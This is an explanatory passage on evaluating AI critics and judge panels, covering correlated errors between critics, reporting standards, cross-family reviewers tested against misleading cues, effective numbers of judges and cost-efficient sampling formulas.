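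The subject's ability to use comments also affects the gain. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gave the same critiques to smaller and larger models, and the larger ones followed them more closely and improved more. A larger gain for one subject therefore doesn't prove the critic was better at reviewing it. When comparing two critics, evaluators should use the same subject and, if possible, put both sets of comments into the same format. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) notes that studies often change the critic, the content and the wording at once.

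### When two critics agree

Agreement between two critics does not confirm their verdicts, so it is no substitute for an answer key. Two critics that each accept 95% of answers at random will agree on about 90% of them without checking anything. Competent critics can also agree because they share a misconception. In Spiro's study, forecasting errors by models from different developers were strongly correlated.

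Suppose two critics each miss 40% of the wrong answers. If their misses are independent, 16% of the wrong answers will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, about 26% will, even though each critic still misses 40%. If they miss the same answers, 40% will get past both, and the second critic will catch no errors that the first missed.

Yang and colleagues treated agreement between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as evidence that both could recognise quality. The two models' scores for the same answers were within one point of each other 91% of the time. This shows that the models apply similar standards, but those standards could still be wrong. Yang and colleagues also compared the models' scores with people's judgements, which is better evidence. On pairs of answers chosen to be difficult, the two agreed 79.8% of the time about whether the answers were equally good.

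Disagreement between the critics is more informative than agreement. If one critic accepts an answer as correct and the other rejects it, one of them must be wrong, so these are good cases for a person to check. The person should also check some answers on which the critics agree, since otherwise mistakes that both critics make will never be found.

### What to report

A reader can judge the critic's independence only if the report describes the set-up in enough detail. For GPT-4o-mini reviewing GPT-4o, it should include:

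| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Models | The dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, and the dates of the runs |
| Prompts and settings | The full text of the answer, critique and revision prompts, the temperature, and any reasoning setting or length limit |
| What the critic saw | Whether it received the question, the reasoning, earlier conversation, an author label or the answer key |
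| Relation to the subject | The record of known, likely and unknown relations |
| Error rates | Misses and false alarms, with the number of wrong and right answers behind each |
| Second critic | The same rates for an unrelated critic of similar skill on the same answers, and the loop's result with each critic |
| Failed calls | How many reviews timed out, broke off or were unreadable, and how they affected the scores |

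Chae and colleagues list the exact identifiers, temperatures and reasoning settings of all ten models. Song recorded only the model each call requested, not the version that replied.

Failed calls should be reported because they can be mistaken for approval. In Song's cross-model study, 14 of the 540 reviews by other models were failed calls, eight of them in a single condition. Song first scored them as reviews that found no errors, which made that condition look worse, and later excluded them.

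Evaluators should also keep the raw text of every review. Song excluded one self-review run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Including or excluding that run changed whether the advantage of a fresh session over a single review in the original session was statistically significant.

The write-up should include the results with the second critic even if they are less favourable, because each gain depends on both the subject model and the critic, as in Tanveer's pilot.

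## Replacing the critic or adding one from another family

If the crossed test shows that a critic misses too many mistakes made by a model from its own family, the evaluator can replace the critic with a model from another family or add one as a second critic. Either change needs its own test, because a critic from another family can also make the answers worse.

### When one model reviews another's reasoning

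Wang and colleagues, whose LLM-DNA distances came up earlier, compared reviewers in *Chain-of-Models*. They used nine models from six families and multiple-choice questions on maths, chemistry, history and psychology. To each question they added one of four misleading cues:

- bandwagon: 87% of respondents supposedly chose a particular wrong option
- authority: leading professors supposedly endorse the wrong option
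- distraction: a plausible but irrelevant paragraph precedes the question
- sycophancy: the user personally thinks the wrong option is right

In every row, Qwen2.5-72B wrote the first answer. A second model then read the same question, including the cue, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The second model's prompt didn't mention bias. Each percentage below comes from about 200 questions, with 50 per subject and cue.

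| Reviewer | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 60.5% |

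GPT-4o's 16-point improvement under authority cues is too large to be chance, while its loss under sycophancy cues is about three questions. But only seven of the 20 combinations of reviewer and cue did better than having no reviewer. The five reviewers averaged 71.9%, nearly six points below Qwen on its own, so picking an unrelated reviewer at random would probably have made the results worse.

Kimi-K2.5 had the oddest results. Answering alone, it resisted bandwagon cues better than any other model, with 87.5% accuracy, but when it reviewed Qwen's answers, accuracy was only 40.0%. Qwen scored 83.0% alone, so Kimi must have overturned many correct answers.

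The review prompt may be part of the cause. The version in the paper's appendix asks for "A or B", but some questions have other correct answers, such as E. The reviewers can't always have followed this instruction, because then none could have scored 80%. Still, a model that took it literally would have lost marks for reasons unrelated to bias.

Wang and colleagues then chose a reviewer for each cue, using half of the questions to choose and the other half to test. Their rule weighted a model's accuracy as a reviewer at 50%, its accuracy alone at 30% and its LLM-DNA distance from Qwen at 20%. It picked GLM-5 for sycophancy and GPT-4o for the other three cues. The result was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% with GPT-4o for every cue and 80.5% without review.

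The whole advantage over GPT-4o came from sycophancy cues, where GLM-5 raised accuracy from 63% to 87%. When the researchers removed each model's accuracy as a reviewer from the rule, it picked Kimi for every cue and the result fell to 66.0%. Testing each model as a reviewer was therefore more useful for choosing one than measuring its distance from Qwen or its own resistance to the cues. The rule requires the evaluator to know which cue a question contains, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

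### Whether family made the difference

Wang and colleagues conclude that review by a model from the same family is not enough, but their related and unrelated reviewers reviewed different models' answers. The related reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, reviewed answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, while the unrelated reviewers all reviewed answers from Qwen2.5-72B.

| Cue | Qwen-7B alone | Qwen-7B reviewed by Qwen-72B | Qwen-72B alone | Qwen-72B reviewed by GPT-4o |
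|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | 67.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% | 88.7% |
| Authority | 45.4% | 74.0% | 66.5% | 82.8% |
| Distraction | 83.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Sycophancy | 82.0% | 72.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Average | 69.5% | 80.7% | 77.6% | 82.4% |

The same-family reviewer raised the average by 11.2 points, while GPT-4o raised it by 4.8. This doesn't prove that reviewers from the same family are better, because Qwen-7B left more mistakes to correct and had a much stronger model correcting them. A crossed design, in which every reviewer checks every model's answers, would have avoided this problem. Still, the same-family pair's average of 80.7% was higher than that of four of the five cross-family pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion.

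The appendix lists a test in which GPT-4o-mini reviews GPT-4o, but the paper gives no result for it. In the paper's worked example of "cross-family correction", GPT-4o corrects GPT-4o-mini, a model from the same family. GPT-4o also had more help than in the procedure the paper describes, since it saw the question with the cue removed and was warned that the earlier reasoning might be biased.

The reviewers in this study decided the final answer, whereas a subject in a self-critique loop can reject a bad comment. This is also why the order of reviewers mattered. Wang and colleagues chained the same six models in three orders and tested each chain on bandwagon cues. Accuracy was 39.0% with Kimi last, 61.5% with GLM-5 last and 83.5% with Qwen-72B last. These figures are close to the 40.0%, 57.5% and 83.0% in the first table, so the last model seems to have largely determined the result. An evaluator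 who wants to benefit from several critics should have them comment separately on the subject's original answer.

### What a second critic adds

Suppose two critics each miss 50% of the subject's errors and object to 10% of its right answers, and the subject revises whenever either critic objects. Only the errors that both critics miss go unrevised. These make up 25% of errors if the misses are independent, and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 37.5% if they have a correlation of 0.5.

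A second critic also adds false alarms. If each critic objects to 10% of right answers, independently of the other, then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of right answers draw at least one objection. The evaluator can instead require both critics to object, which reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. The next table applies both rules to subjects that, as in the earlier examples, repair half of the wrong answers they revise and spoil 30% of the right ones. It uses the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

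| Revise when | Correlation | Errors missed | False alarms | Net effect, 80% subject | Net effect, 90% subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only critic objects | – | 50% | 10% | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| Either critic objects | 0 | 25% | 19% | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Either critic objects | 0.5 | 37.5% | 14.5% | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| Both critics object | 0 | 75% | 1% | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| Both critics object | 0.5 | 62.5% | 5.5% | +2.4 | +0.4 |

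For the 80% subject, a second critic, even an independent one, hardly changes the result, whether the subject acts on every objection or waits for two. For the 90% subject, the choice of rule matters more than the extra critic's independence. Acting on every objection makes the loop more harmful, while waiting for two makes it slightly useful. A real subject may give more weight to two objections than to one, which would increase both repairs and damage.

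For critics that vote, a formula from survey sampling gives the *effective number* of critics, which is how many independent ones would produce an equally steady average:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of critics and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three critics with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent critics. Adding critics moves this number closer to 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 at this correlation, so no panel can be equivalent to more than two independent critics.

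### Mixed panels of judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for mixing model families in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They replaced GPT-4 as a judge with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge decided whether a model's answer matched a reference answer. The table gives each judge's agreement with people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

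| Question set | GPT-4 | Best small judge alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 at the time and treated different models' answers more evenly than any single judge did. But one well-chosen small judge agreed with people almost as often as the panel did. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to its prompt, since the score rose to 0.725 when Verga and colleagues added an instruction not to overthink. They didn't test maths or reasoning, and a critic without a reference answer has a harder task.

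Kohli (2026) measured how independent such panels are in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. An average pair was equivalent to 1.45 independent judges, and an average trio to 1.69.

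The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than the best judge, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An evaluator needs an answer key to identify the best judge, but only for a pilot.

Kohli's answer key was the most common choice among 100 people, who often disagreed, so two models that shared a reasonable minority reading would count as making the same error. This can't explain most of the result, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with definite right answers.

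Choosing a critic from another family offered little protection against shared errors. Errors by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.437, not much above the 0.389 average for unrelated pairs. The three pairs with the highest correlations all combined models from different families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.588. By the overlap formula given earlier, GPT-4o-mini would also be wrong on about 64% of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and Claude on about 69%, even though Claude was more accurate overall. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude would therefore not have reduced shared errors on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.161, so pairs with less correlated errors exist, but the evaluator has to look for them.

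Choosing the best judge from each family can backfire. Kohli's seven best were worth 1.93, compared with 2.09 for an average set of seven from the same nine, because the strongest judges failed on the same difficult questions.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 judges on the same three sentence tests and got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also tried to improve panels of the five or seven most accurate judges by replacing at most two with less accurate judges whose errors were more varied. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but some of that gain may be luck, because they searched thousands of panels and scored them on the same questions they had used for the search.

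Mixing families may do more to limit judges' preference for their own family than to prevent shared errors. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's make-up changed 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a family-balanced panel. An evaluator who ranks models from several developers therefore has good reason to use the same balanced panel for all of them. A balanced panel may still be unfair, because Goel and colleagues found that judges also favoured similar models from other families.

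### Three ways to spend a small budget

Suppose GPT-6 Astra is the subject, GPT-6 Luna is its current critic, and the evaluator can afford a little more than Luna costs. At the text lengths and November 2026 prices used earlier, Astra's answer costs $0.045 and its revision costs $0.056. A critique costs $0.0003 from either Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, and $0.0120 from Claude Opus 5.5.

The table shows the cost of 1,000 questions for a subject that gets 80% right and revises only after an objection. It assumes that both small critics have the error rates from the two-critic example and a correlation of 0.5. The totals include $45 for the first answers.

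| Set-up | Critiques | Revisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku on every answer | $0.30 | $10.08 | $55.38 |
| Haiku and Luna, revise if either objects | $0.60 | $13.85 | $59.45 |
| Haiku and Luna, revise if both object | $0.60 | $7.02 | $52.62 |
| Haiku on every answer, Opus on a random 10% | $1.50 | $10.08 | $56.58 |

Replacing Luna with Haiku costs nothing extra, so it makes sense to try first. In the invented crossed test, the related critic missed 55% of one subject's errors and the unrelated critic missed 42%. If their false-alarm rates were equal, using the unrelated critic would add 20 × 0.13 × 0.5 = 1.3 points to the score of a subject with 80% accuracy. There would be no gain if Haiku missed as many errors as Luna.

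Keeping both critics and acting on every objection costs about $4 more than Haiku alone and adds only 0.2 points of accuracy. Nearly all of the extra money goes to Astra's revisions. Requiring both critics to object is the cheapest option in the table because it leads to fewer revisions. It lowers accuracy by 0.2 points with this subject, but with a 90% subject it would also be the better rule.

Opus on a random sample serves a different purpose. It helps the evaluator measure how the small critic's verdicts differ from a stronger critic's, but 900 of the 1,000 answers still depend on Haiku alone. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give a way to combine the two sets of verdicts. Let G be the small critic's verdict and H the stronger one's, with 1 for an objection and 0 for none. Let p be the chance that an answer enters the sample,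 and s be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

corrected objection rate = average over all answers of G + (H − G) × s ÷ p

For example, Haiku objects to 180 of the 1,000 answers. In the sample of 100, Haiku objects to 19 and Opus to 25. Opus's six extra objections scale up to 60 in the full set, so the corrected rate is (180 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 24%. With a sample this small, Opus's objection rate on all 1,000 answers could plausibly be from 18% to 30%.

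Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the most economical sampling rate:

p = √((cost of small critic ÷ cost of stronger critic) × D ÷ (V − D))

For yes-or-no verdicts, D is the share of answers on which the critics disagree. V is the variance of the stronger critic's verdicts, here 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182. If Haiku and Opus disagree on 10% of answers, the best rate is √(0.025 × 0.10 ÷ 0.082), or about 17%. If they disagree on more than about 18%, the evaluator should use Opus alone, because Haiku's verdicts don't improve the estimate enough to justify their price.

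This calculation covers only the cost of reviewing, so it suits answers the evaluator has already saved. When each additional question also needs a new $0.045 answer from Astra, having Opus review every answer is better value than generating more answers for Haiku to review.

The evaluator could also send Opus the answers on which Haiku is least certain. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a method by Jung and colleagues that moves from cheaper to stronger judges in this way. This uses the expensive reviews on the answers most likely to need them, but those answers are not typical of the rest. To keep the corrected average unbiased, the evaluator must give every answer some known chance of selection and divide each difference by that chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that uneven sampling helped most when some items were much harder than others.

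Either kind of sample corrects Haiku's verdicts towards those of Opus, which may also be wrong. The two models come from the same family, so they may overlook some of the same mistakes. The formula works equally well with a person as the stronger reviewer, which may be affordable for 100 answers.
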